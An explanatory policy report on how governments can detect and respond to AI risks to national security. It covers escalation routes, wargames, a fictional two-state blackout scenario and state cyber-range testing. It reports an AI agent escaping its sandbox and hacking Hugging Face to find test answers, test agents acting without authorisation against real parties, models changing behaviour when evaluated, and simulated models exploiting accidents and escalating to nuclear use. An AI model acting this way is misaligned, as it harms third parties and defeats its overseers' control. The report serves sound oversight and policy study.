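# How governments can organise for AI risks to national security and international stability

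## What counts as an AI risk to national security?

An AI risk to national security is the possibility that an AI system, through failure or misuse, will cause harm that neither its maker nor a sector regulator can contain, and that threatens a state's defence, essential services, political order or relations with other states. Most AI failures are far less serious. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent, for example, is a problem for a court and perhaps a professional body. The failures that governments now plan for are much rarer, and they can be hard to recognise early because a software fault and a hostile act may look alike at first.

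The main concern is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At the end of 2026, they can solve mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies acknowledged in a joint statement on 2 December that this skill has direct consequences for the codes that protect digital communication. When frontier models work as agents, carrying out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision, they can also find unknown flaws in software and break into a company's live systems.

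### Who knows what the models can do

Frontier AI started in private firms, and the companies that build frontier models know far more about them than almost any government does. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (Reddie, Stephenson and Lim, 2026), a briefing for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that nuclear weapons and the internet both started inside government, so the state employed the first experts on each.

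*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, attributes much of the imbalance between governments and AI companies to money. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. An AI security institute, called a "safety institute" in some countries, is a state body that tests frontier models and advises government on their risks. Most agencies lack computing power and staff comparable to the companies', so they rely on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily. They usually cannot compel a firm to hand over its training data or safety test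 results. Firms have commercial reasons to withhold this information, since competition rewards secrecy, and security reasons, since news of a weakness can help an attacker. Wilkinson and colleagues make an exception for China, where the state directs the laboratories.

The UK AI Security Institute relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. It has tested models since November 2023 in areas that bear on national security, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge the institute highly effective but note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the San Francisco firm that makes the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from the institute. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions about the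 report in the House of Commons and acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

### Incident, crisis and loss of control

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or nearly does. Near misses count because they can expose a weakness before anyone gets hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sequence of tests that sorts incidents into three groups: those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that warrant sharing information or offering help ("alert"), and those that need no international response ("discard"). One test covers near misses, so an event that did little damage can still lead to an alert if it points to a wider weakness.

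An AI crisis is one or more AI incidents that require decisions from the head of government or from several states at once. The amount of damage alone does not determine whether an incident is a crisis. An outage at an AI provider might cost businesses a lot of money without requiring a minister's involvement, whereas evidence that an unreleased model had copied itself onto rented servers could require it within hours, before anyone had been harmed. Incidents can grow into crises in several ways, some technical and some caused by governments misreading one another.

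Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can range from mild to severe. In a mild case, a model escapes a test environment and its developer then shuts it down. In a severe case, no one can shut the system down, because copies run on machines the developer cannot reach or because institutions have come to depend on it.

Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement. It need not cause harm in itself, but it bears on security because it could shorten the time between generations of models, leaving outsiders less time to test them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI posing a threat to the human species within ten years. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*,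 he thought the risk from current models was low but worried that recursive self-improvement would lead to "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. The term can cause confusion because American agencies now use "Super Intelligence" for advanced AI in general, including today's models. Developers already use AI in their ordinary work, so it is hard to say where recursive self-improvement begins. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses how to distinguish it from routine AI development and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

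### Where a regulator's reach ends

A regulator can handle an AI risk if it has authority over the firm responsible and the harm stays mostly inside the sector it supervises. For example, a British bank might adopt a model that misjudges which borrowers can repay. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, can press the bank to correct the model or stop using it, and the prime minister doesn't need to be involved. Regulators already deal with AI in finance, and *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) answers a ministerial letter on the subject. A regulator may not be enough if dozens of banks depend on the same model and it fails in all of them at once. Wilkinson and colleagues count frozen financial markets among the forms an AI crisis could take.

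The weaknesses that AI recently exposed in cryptography are a clear case of a risk to national security. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital information secret, protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks, and helps secure electrical grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). In a joint statement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on 5 December that researchers at the two firms had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the findings to the US government. On 2 December the NSA had told operators of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to "post-quantum" cryptography, a set of newer methods built on different mathematics and designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

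No regulator could have dealt with these flaws alone, because every sector uses the same few cryptographic methods, as do the state's own secret networks. A foreign laboratory might find the same flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. So far, the three US agencies have seen no "immediate and widespread threat", and the firms agree, although both are bringing forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Outsiders cannot check that reassurance, because neither the firms nor the government has identified the affected standards or explained whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

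The borderline case is an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during an evaluation. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that an AI agent got out of the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing it and reached the open internet. It then found and exploited unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where it was looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test it was taking. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

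The July incident matters for national security because a developer had lost control of a model that could break into a well-run technology company, and nothing about the method confined it to companies. This is true even though the target was a private firm, the agent's aim was narrow and the developer admitted what had happened. Had the agent entered a defence ministry's network, officials might have spent those five days suspecting a foreign state. Gomez and colleagues propose three conditions for immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the escape or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; and loss of developer control. The July incident appears to meet the last of these. A rule based on damage would probably have ranked it much lower. After the incident, a UK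 Parliament committee letter asked the government whether reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient.

### Four classes of severe threat

People who plan for AI emergencies need a manageable list of what could go badly wrong. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses four classes of risk.

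AI increases the threat of cyberattack by making a scarce skill more widely available. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models are now becoming able to do that work. Because computer systems depend on one another, even a limited breach can spread to power, transport or payments.

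In an AI-assisted biological attack, a small group uses a model's help to engineer and release a pathogen it could not have produced alone. The disease then spreads across borders by itself.

Loss of control causes harm when an AI system keeps acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it in a setting where its actions matter, such as finance or military operations.

Concentration of power means that a person, company or faction uses AI to gain or keep power that law and elections would otherwise deny them. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a coup that combines mass automated propaganda, faked video or audio of national leaders and cyberattacks on state infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues' scenarios for this risk differ in, among other things, whether the actor is authorised to use the AI for that purpose. Those responsible may therefore already hold office, which makes it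 awkward to rely on the government's own emergency systems to deal with the threat.

The classes overlap, with the Hugging Face intrusion belonging to two of them, and they leave out some risks. Mengesha and colleagues preferred classes with clear trigger events or tangible harms, because these make it easier to tell when a crisis has begun. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, instead divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Wilkinson and colleagues treat a simultaneous failure at the main AI providers that stops banks, hospitals and food distribution as a systemic risk. Such a failure fits none of the four classes well, because it involves no attack and no escaped model.

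How much weight the list deserves depends on what sort of technology AI is, which is disputed. In a May 2026 briefing, FAS sets out three views and applies them to cyberattack. Those who think AI is overhyped believe the danger is exaggerated. Those who see it as a powerful but "normal" technology expect defences to spread over a couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence foresee autonomous attacks beyond human control in the near future, and want regulation to change drastically. FAS wrote then that fully autonomous operations might remain limited, but the July intrusion and the cryptographic discoveries have since made the first view harder to hold. These events are much weaker evidence for choosing between the other two views, because defenders learned of the weaknesses in time to start replacing the affected systems, much as the "normal technology"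 camp would predict.

### Six tasks for any government

Mengesha and colleagues suggest a simple way to find the gaps in a state's arrangements. Imagine that an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers today. Who would notice? Which agency would own the problem, whom should it consult, and what legal powers would it need to stop the model? Whatever its constitution, a government facing such an event has six tasks, in this order:

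1. Detect the event. The first signs would probably lie in the records of the developer or the cloud company, so the state needs either its own means of looking or a firm that reports promptly.
2. Assess it: whether AI was the cause, what the system can do, and whether a person or a foreign state is behind it.
3. Decide on a response, which requires someone with the legal authority to choose and with access to people who understand the model.
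4. Contain the harm, for instance by having the model shut down, cutting off its computing power or distributing a software fix.
5. Communicate with the public, the affected companies and other governments, early enough to head off panic or a false accusation.
6. Recover, by restoring services, hunting for remaining copies and repairing the weakness that let the event happen.

Real events don't follow this order neatly, and in the cryptography case private firms did much of the work. They detected the weaknesses, advised the government as it assessed them, and restricted access to the findings. Communication went worst. Johnson describes a week in which a lack of information led to increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days from exposure. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that NIST, the US body responsible for civilian cryptography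 standards, issued a single statement that named no algorithms, and that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. However, every detail that reassures a bank might also help an attacker, and the firms say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Still, a government that had decided beforehand who would speak, and how much they could reveal, might have avoided some of the alarm.

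### Why the question reached a summit in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Within months, heads of government were discussing risks that had mainly worried specialists. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments had few means of judging whether the companies were right about their own products, and little law to apply if they were. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which came only on 30 October, put few binding constraints on model development, in the view of Wilkinson and colleagues. National rules were also limited because a model trained in one country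 could do harm in any other, and a state that restrained its own firms had no assurance that its rivals would follow. In June Britain announced that it would host an international meeting on the misuse of frontier models and the loss of control over them. Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the first in a series of summits that also helped to spread state testing institutes beyond Britain.

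## How could an AI incident grow into an international crisis?

An AI incident escalates when it grows into a confrontation between states or a threat to national security. This can happen even if no government wants a confrontation, because ministers often have to respond before they know what happened. There are four ways an incident could escalate. A government may blame another state for an attack before it knows the source. A rival may mistake an accident for a deliberate act. Military AI may leave leaders less time to decide. Finally, a state may act first because it fears that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

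Parts of each route have already happened, but no publicly known AI incident has followed one all the way to an international crisis. Much of the evidence therefore comes from exercises in which officials, experts or AI models play out an invented crisis.

### Blaming a state too soon

In 2015 an attacker took down parts of Ukraine's power grid. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in 2017 that the forensic evidence and political circumstances suggested Russian involvement but did not prove it. AI makes such doubt more common. A skilled attack used to point towards a state, because few others had the skill. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with people at offensive cyber operations and reached the conclusion stated in the title. They also call for harder tests, with defenders who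 fight back.

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might respond to such doubt. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise with a total of 50 players. They played the US Principals Committee, the cabinet members who advise the president on national security. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it.

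The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected an AI agent acting on its own, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. A president cannot mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess would be hard to reverse. Players also leaned towards more aggressive options when they feared further attacks, and that fear is likely to be greatest in the first hours, when there is the least evidence.

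*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson's report on wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes policymakers as having no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. In one scenario, a massive attack on the American grid coincided with a new Russian offensive in Ukraine, and there was very little confidence about who was responsible for the attack. The timing alone would make Russia the obvious suspect.

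Sometimes the obvious suspect is responsible for an attack, and a government that waits for proof gives the attacker more time. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which members of Congress played the US government in a Taiwan crisis, against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI software that schedules cargo. Over three moves, the agent closed West Coast ports for three to five days, then added attacks on logistics companies, and finally attacked the data that planners use to route supplies. The attacks did little permanent damage but gained time, while American leaders would have been working out whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one.

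Military retaliation, especially against the wrong state, is the speculative step on this route. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), cyber conflict has so far escalated within cyberspace but not beyond it. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected. He thinks AI will change all three characteristics that kept them limited, though to different degrees. The record is reassuring, but people with scarce skills planned and ran most of these operations.

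A national cyber agency or intelligence service can interrupt this route by telling ministers how confident it is, and by separating the question of who is to blame from the question of what to do first. Smith and colleagues' players listed "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever is responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and military command networks, or isolating data centres that an attacker may have entered. A government can save further time by agreeing in advance on thresholds, the levels of danger at which it must take a stated action. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for large-scale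 cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem.

### Mistaking an accident for an attack

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how an AI incident could begin to grow into an international crisis. TechCentral.ie reports that two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent. A victim cannot tell that from its own records, which show stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, much as they would if a foreign intelligence service had broken in.

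The scenario becomes speculative when the victim is a hostile government. That government would have to believe that its rival's leading laboratory had lost control of a model by mistake, and it would hear this from the party that would benefit most from the excuse. FAS warns that even a limited cyber incident can raise the risk of misperception. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes an exercise built on this ambiguity, in which participants received unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, and then signs of foreign interference.

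*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises in which three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The software occasionally replaced a player's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that player was told it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves, and some players chose to exploit them. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and that it could use this reputation to hold on to territory. A government whose AI caused an accident might also be tempted to stay silent for a few days to see whether its rival backs down.

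An AI security institute could stop this escalation if it can examine the model and the developer's logs within hours, so that the government can give a rival more evidence than the company's word. The government also needs an incident channel, an agreed line by which one state warns another of a serious AI incident. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, players wanted a back channel of this kind to Beijing about rogue AI, set up in advance so that both sides would already know the subject.

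### Less time to decide

Armed forces are starting to use language models in routine staff work. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026), but a model can still shape the assessments and options that reach the person deciding. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that AI may leave less time to respond and make failures harder to correct. A leader who has eight minutes to decide and one machine-written summary to rely on is formally in control but may have little opportunity to exercise that control.

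Some writers predict "flash wars", in which automated systems on both sides escalate faster than people can stop them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that most writing on AI and war focuses more on risks and ethics than on what AI might do for bargaining between states. Speed can also help leaders. If software finds the relevant satellite image in a minute instead of an hour, a leader has 59 more minutes to think.

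Payne's games suggest that deadlines can make an AI model more willing to escalate. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but it won 75% of the games with one and used at least tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's escalation scale, where 450 marks the first use of a tactical nuclear weapon and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other details in the scenario. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have rewarded boldness.

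Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI, found much more restraint with a different method. They put 151 scenarios to eight models as single multiple-choice questions, varied the country that the model was advising, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to use nuclear weapons was less than 2% for every model. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. Both results can be right, because a question that lists "no escalation" as an option is an easier test of restraint than a long contest against an opponent who keeps pushing.

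The models' inconsistency is the more troubling finding for a government that wants AI advice in a crisis. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks only once would not see this. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and Jensen and colleagues decline to call it bias.

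*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier simulation in which eight AI "nations" chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Every model escalated at first, and nobody could find a pattern that would have predicted when.

AI is already used in defence work, and its erratic advice is well documented in simulations, but the idea that a leader would follow such advice into war is speculative. Defence ministries have the best chance to intervene, before a crisis begins. They can put the same question to a system many times, with and without a deadline, and refuse to buy one whose answers vary widely. FAS also recommends independent review, logs that auditors can inspect, and tests of how people behave when they work with the system. A head of government could also forbid raising the alert level of nuclear forces in response to an AI warning until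 a separate source confirms it.

### Acting before a rival takes the lead

The fourth route can begin without any failure at all. A laboratory announces a breakthrough, or spies report one, and a rival government concludes that it has months left before it falls behind for good. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that fear of this kind could keep the peace. The authors are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It has five premises:

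1. The first state to build and control superintelligence could gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. Such an AI would speed up all military research, and it might undo nuclear deterrence by locating hidden submarines and missile launchers or by making missile defence work.
2. A state that builds superintelligence and loses control of it endangers everyone. Rivals are therefore in danger whether the project goes well or badly.
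3. Rivals will not wait to find out which. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.
4. Sabotage is easier than protection. A rival can bribe an insider to corrupt training data, degrade a training run by hacking, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Building underground takes three to five times as long, raises the cost to several hundred billion dollars and does not keep out hackers or insiders.
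5. Every state can see this. None can expect to complete a bid for monopoly, so none should start.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position but will have to maintain it deliberately, as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences in 1972. They want states to define the steps from espionage to open attack, place large data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

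Anyone who sees AI as a "normal" technology that spreads slowly will reject the first premise, since a lead of a few months would then not decide much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that a sabotage standoff may come about by default, but argues that it would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that the ability to sabotage will last. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage impossible, and stronger computer security could do the same for cyberattacks. That would leave only missiles, and a peace that rests on the threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres is dangerously unstable.

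The plan's need for secrecy also conflicts with its aim of deterrence. Covert sabotage works only if the victim does not notice it, but deterrence requires each side to understand what the other will do and why. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives a saboteur cover. This also means that a state expecting sabotage may mistake an ordinary bug for an attack and retaliate.

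RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) used six runs of one scenario to examine how American officials and experts might reason in a crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work. In the scenario, China had launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company announced that it had reached it. Players who thought that the first to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China, and they were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players more worried about the technology itself preferred an understanding with Beijing. Payne reports "act now" reasoning in all his games about a rising and a declining power, but this is weak support, because the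 rising power's instructions included a warning that its opportunity might not return.

Competition between states and spying on rival laboratories are familiar, and sabotage has a precedent in Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. A decisive lead in AI and an attack to prevent one both remain speculative. Because so much depends on what leaders believe about a rival's progress, the most useful way to interrupt the escalation is to have a body that can check those beliefs. The players in Predd and colleagues' game wanted government to be able to judge quickly whether a reported breakthrough was real and whether its advantage would last. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that, if the United States took over AGI development, it should have a geopolitics division to track rivals' progress and keep plans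 ready for threats of military action, the theft of a model and a rival reaching AGI.

### What the exercises cannot show

Governments cannot use any of these exercises to estimate how likely a crisis is, because the organisers begin by assuming one. Most are also small. In the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts and only 17 were current or former government principals and staff. Everyone played the American side, so the results don't show how Beijing would have responded. In Red Kraken, software built from past operations played China, but Chinese leaders might do something new.

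Repeating exercises helps somewhat. Girven, of RAND, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours in the year to October 2025. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) adds ten exercises, with 119 participants, about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident. However, they all share one format, so a flaw in it would recur in every run. Games between AI models avoid the problem of small numbers, but *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026) objects that they reveal little about nuclear conflict under human control, and humans would probably still control a real war. Exercises are good at exposing missing plans, powers and contacts. If one simulated cabinet after another asks for a telephone line that does not exist, the exercises have revealed a real gap, however artificial the scenario.

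### A power-grid attack over 72 hours

Imagine two nuclear powers, Arden and Corvia, that dispute a strait where Corvia's navy is holding an exercise. A criminal gang in a third country has rented computers in a Corvian data centre and set an AI agent to break into companies that make power-grid software, so that the gang can extort them. The agent gets much further than the gang planned. Neither government knows the gang exists.

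**Hours 0 to 6.** On a January evening, substations across northern Arden switch off and five million people lose power. Engineers first suspect a faulty update. By hour 4 they find an intruder, and the number of simultaneous break-ins suggests the work of AI agents. By hour 6 they trace the traffic to Corvia.

**Hours 6 to 18.** Arden's prime minister meets her security ministers. The intelligence chief thinks Corvia is probably responsible but has low confidence in that judgement. The head of the cyber agency points out that anyone can rent a server. Ministers agree on steps that make sense whatever the cause turns out to be. They put substations under manual control, cut the grid's links to outside suppliers and move generators to hospitals. At hour 11, someone leaks Corvia's name to the press. The government could still limit the damage by publishing what it knows and how sure it is,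 but it says nothing. By morning the opposition is demanding retaliation.

**Hours 18 to 30.** Arden disperses its bombers and sends submarines to sea in case the blackout is the start of an assault on the strait. Corvia's military uses AI to sort satellite images and radio signals, and the system rates these movements as probable preparation for a strike. Officers give Corvia's president 40 minutes to decide whether to move his mobile missiles out of their bases, and he moves them. Arden's analysts see the missiles on the road and take them as a sign of guilt. Each side's precautions have made the other more afraid, though neither government has attacked.

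**Hours 30 to 42.** More substations fail. Arden's cyber command offers to disable the Corvian data centre, which would probably stop the agent. But the same building houses Corvia's largest AI training project. Corvian officials have long expected a rival to sabotage that project, and would readily believe that Arden was using the blackout as a pretext to do so.

At hour 42 the prime minister must decide whether to approve the operation. If she does, Corvian hospitals and payment systems that depend on the data centre will also fail. Arden would have acted on only a suspicion, and Corvia would have proof of a state attack on its territory. Corvia's president would be under heavy pressure to hit Arden's grid in return, and a gang's attempt at extortion would have started the war that both states feared.

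She telephones him instead. She gives him a list of server addresses and times, without accusing him of anything or revealing how Arden obtained them. She asks him to have the data centre's owner freeze those accounts within six hours, and tells him the bombers will stay where they are in the meantime. Corvia would give up very little by complying. The request is an imperfect test, since a guilty government could comply just as easily.

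**Hours 42 to 72.** The company freezes the accounts at hour 47, and the attacks stop within the hour. The company's records include payments from the third country and the agent's instructions, which concern ransom. Corvia gives Arden copies. Some of Arden's analysts suspect forgery, so the cyber agency compares the records with traces the agent left in Arden's own substations, and most of them match. The two governments agree on times for their bombers and missiles to return to base, and each watches the other's return.

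At hour 72 most homes have power again. Arden's intelligence chief now considers a criminal source likely and an order from the Corvian state unlikely. Three days is a short time in which to reach such a judgement. The public waited five days for an answer about Hugging Face, even though the developer was willing to admit responsibility. Arden's investigators still cannot say whether Corvian intelligence knew about the gang, or whether copies of the agent are running elsewhere.

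## How can a government see the danger early?

A government can learn about a dangerous AI system from its own tests, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, legally required incident reports, intelligence, and the press and public. Each source leaves a large gap. For example, a test can reveal a model's capabilities before anyone misuses them, but not who intends to misuse them. An incident report identifies a real event, but only after it has happened.

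### Testing the models

By testing AI models itself, a government can learn of a danger before anyone gets hurt. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. The testers first switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse to hack, because they want to find the limit of what the model can do.

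On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

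In April the leading model had struggled with a much easier network. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, and its designers planted a way in. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish it, but in AISI's tests it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Its builders had also put the design through a security review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

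The models had no safeguards and faced no security team trying to stop them, and a mistake in the setup gave them more access at the start than the testers intended. These conditions favoured the models, so the result doesn't show that an OpenAI customer could break into a real company. It is more relevant to an attacker who has stolen a model or found a way round its safeguards. At $168 a run, an attacker who needs only one success could make about 60 attempts for $10,000.

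The test also gave the government an independent check on a company's assessment of its own product. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that level, and the institute considers its own results consistent with a Critical rating for both models. The institute published its results after Astra's public release, too late to affect that decision, but they could still warn the people who defend networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's national cyber agency, responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

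Testing the best models also gives a government some warning of what will soon be available to everyone. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and no company can switch off, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber ability. It later measured a smaller gap, but cautioned that the gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match the frontier's most recent jumps. If they do, a government has perhaps half a year to prepare after a result like Zero Energy.

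A poor test score is much weaker evidence of a model's abilities than a good one. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, but one that fails may have had too little time, poor tools or a reason to hold back. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* notes that some models can tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. The institute also cannot test a model that a company withholds, even though that model may matter most.

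Tests can themselves cause incidents. AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute disclosed it a week later.

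### The letter of 29 November

Two days before the Zero Energy result, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister about AI that builds better AI, a danger that no cyber range measures directly. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and it appeared the next day as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

The directors wrote that AI companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They are more definite that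 there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

Part of their evidence is growth in the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own, which the institute tracks. That length had been doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. Shortening the doubling time from eight months to five raises annual growth in task length from 2.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

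This trend is good evidence that models are getting better at long pieces of technical work, but only indirect evidence about self-improvement. A model might become an excellent hacker and still be poor at choosing which AI experiments to run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gathered more direct evidence by studying research inside Anthropic. It estimated that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

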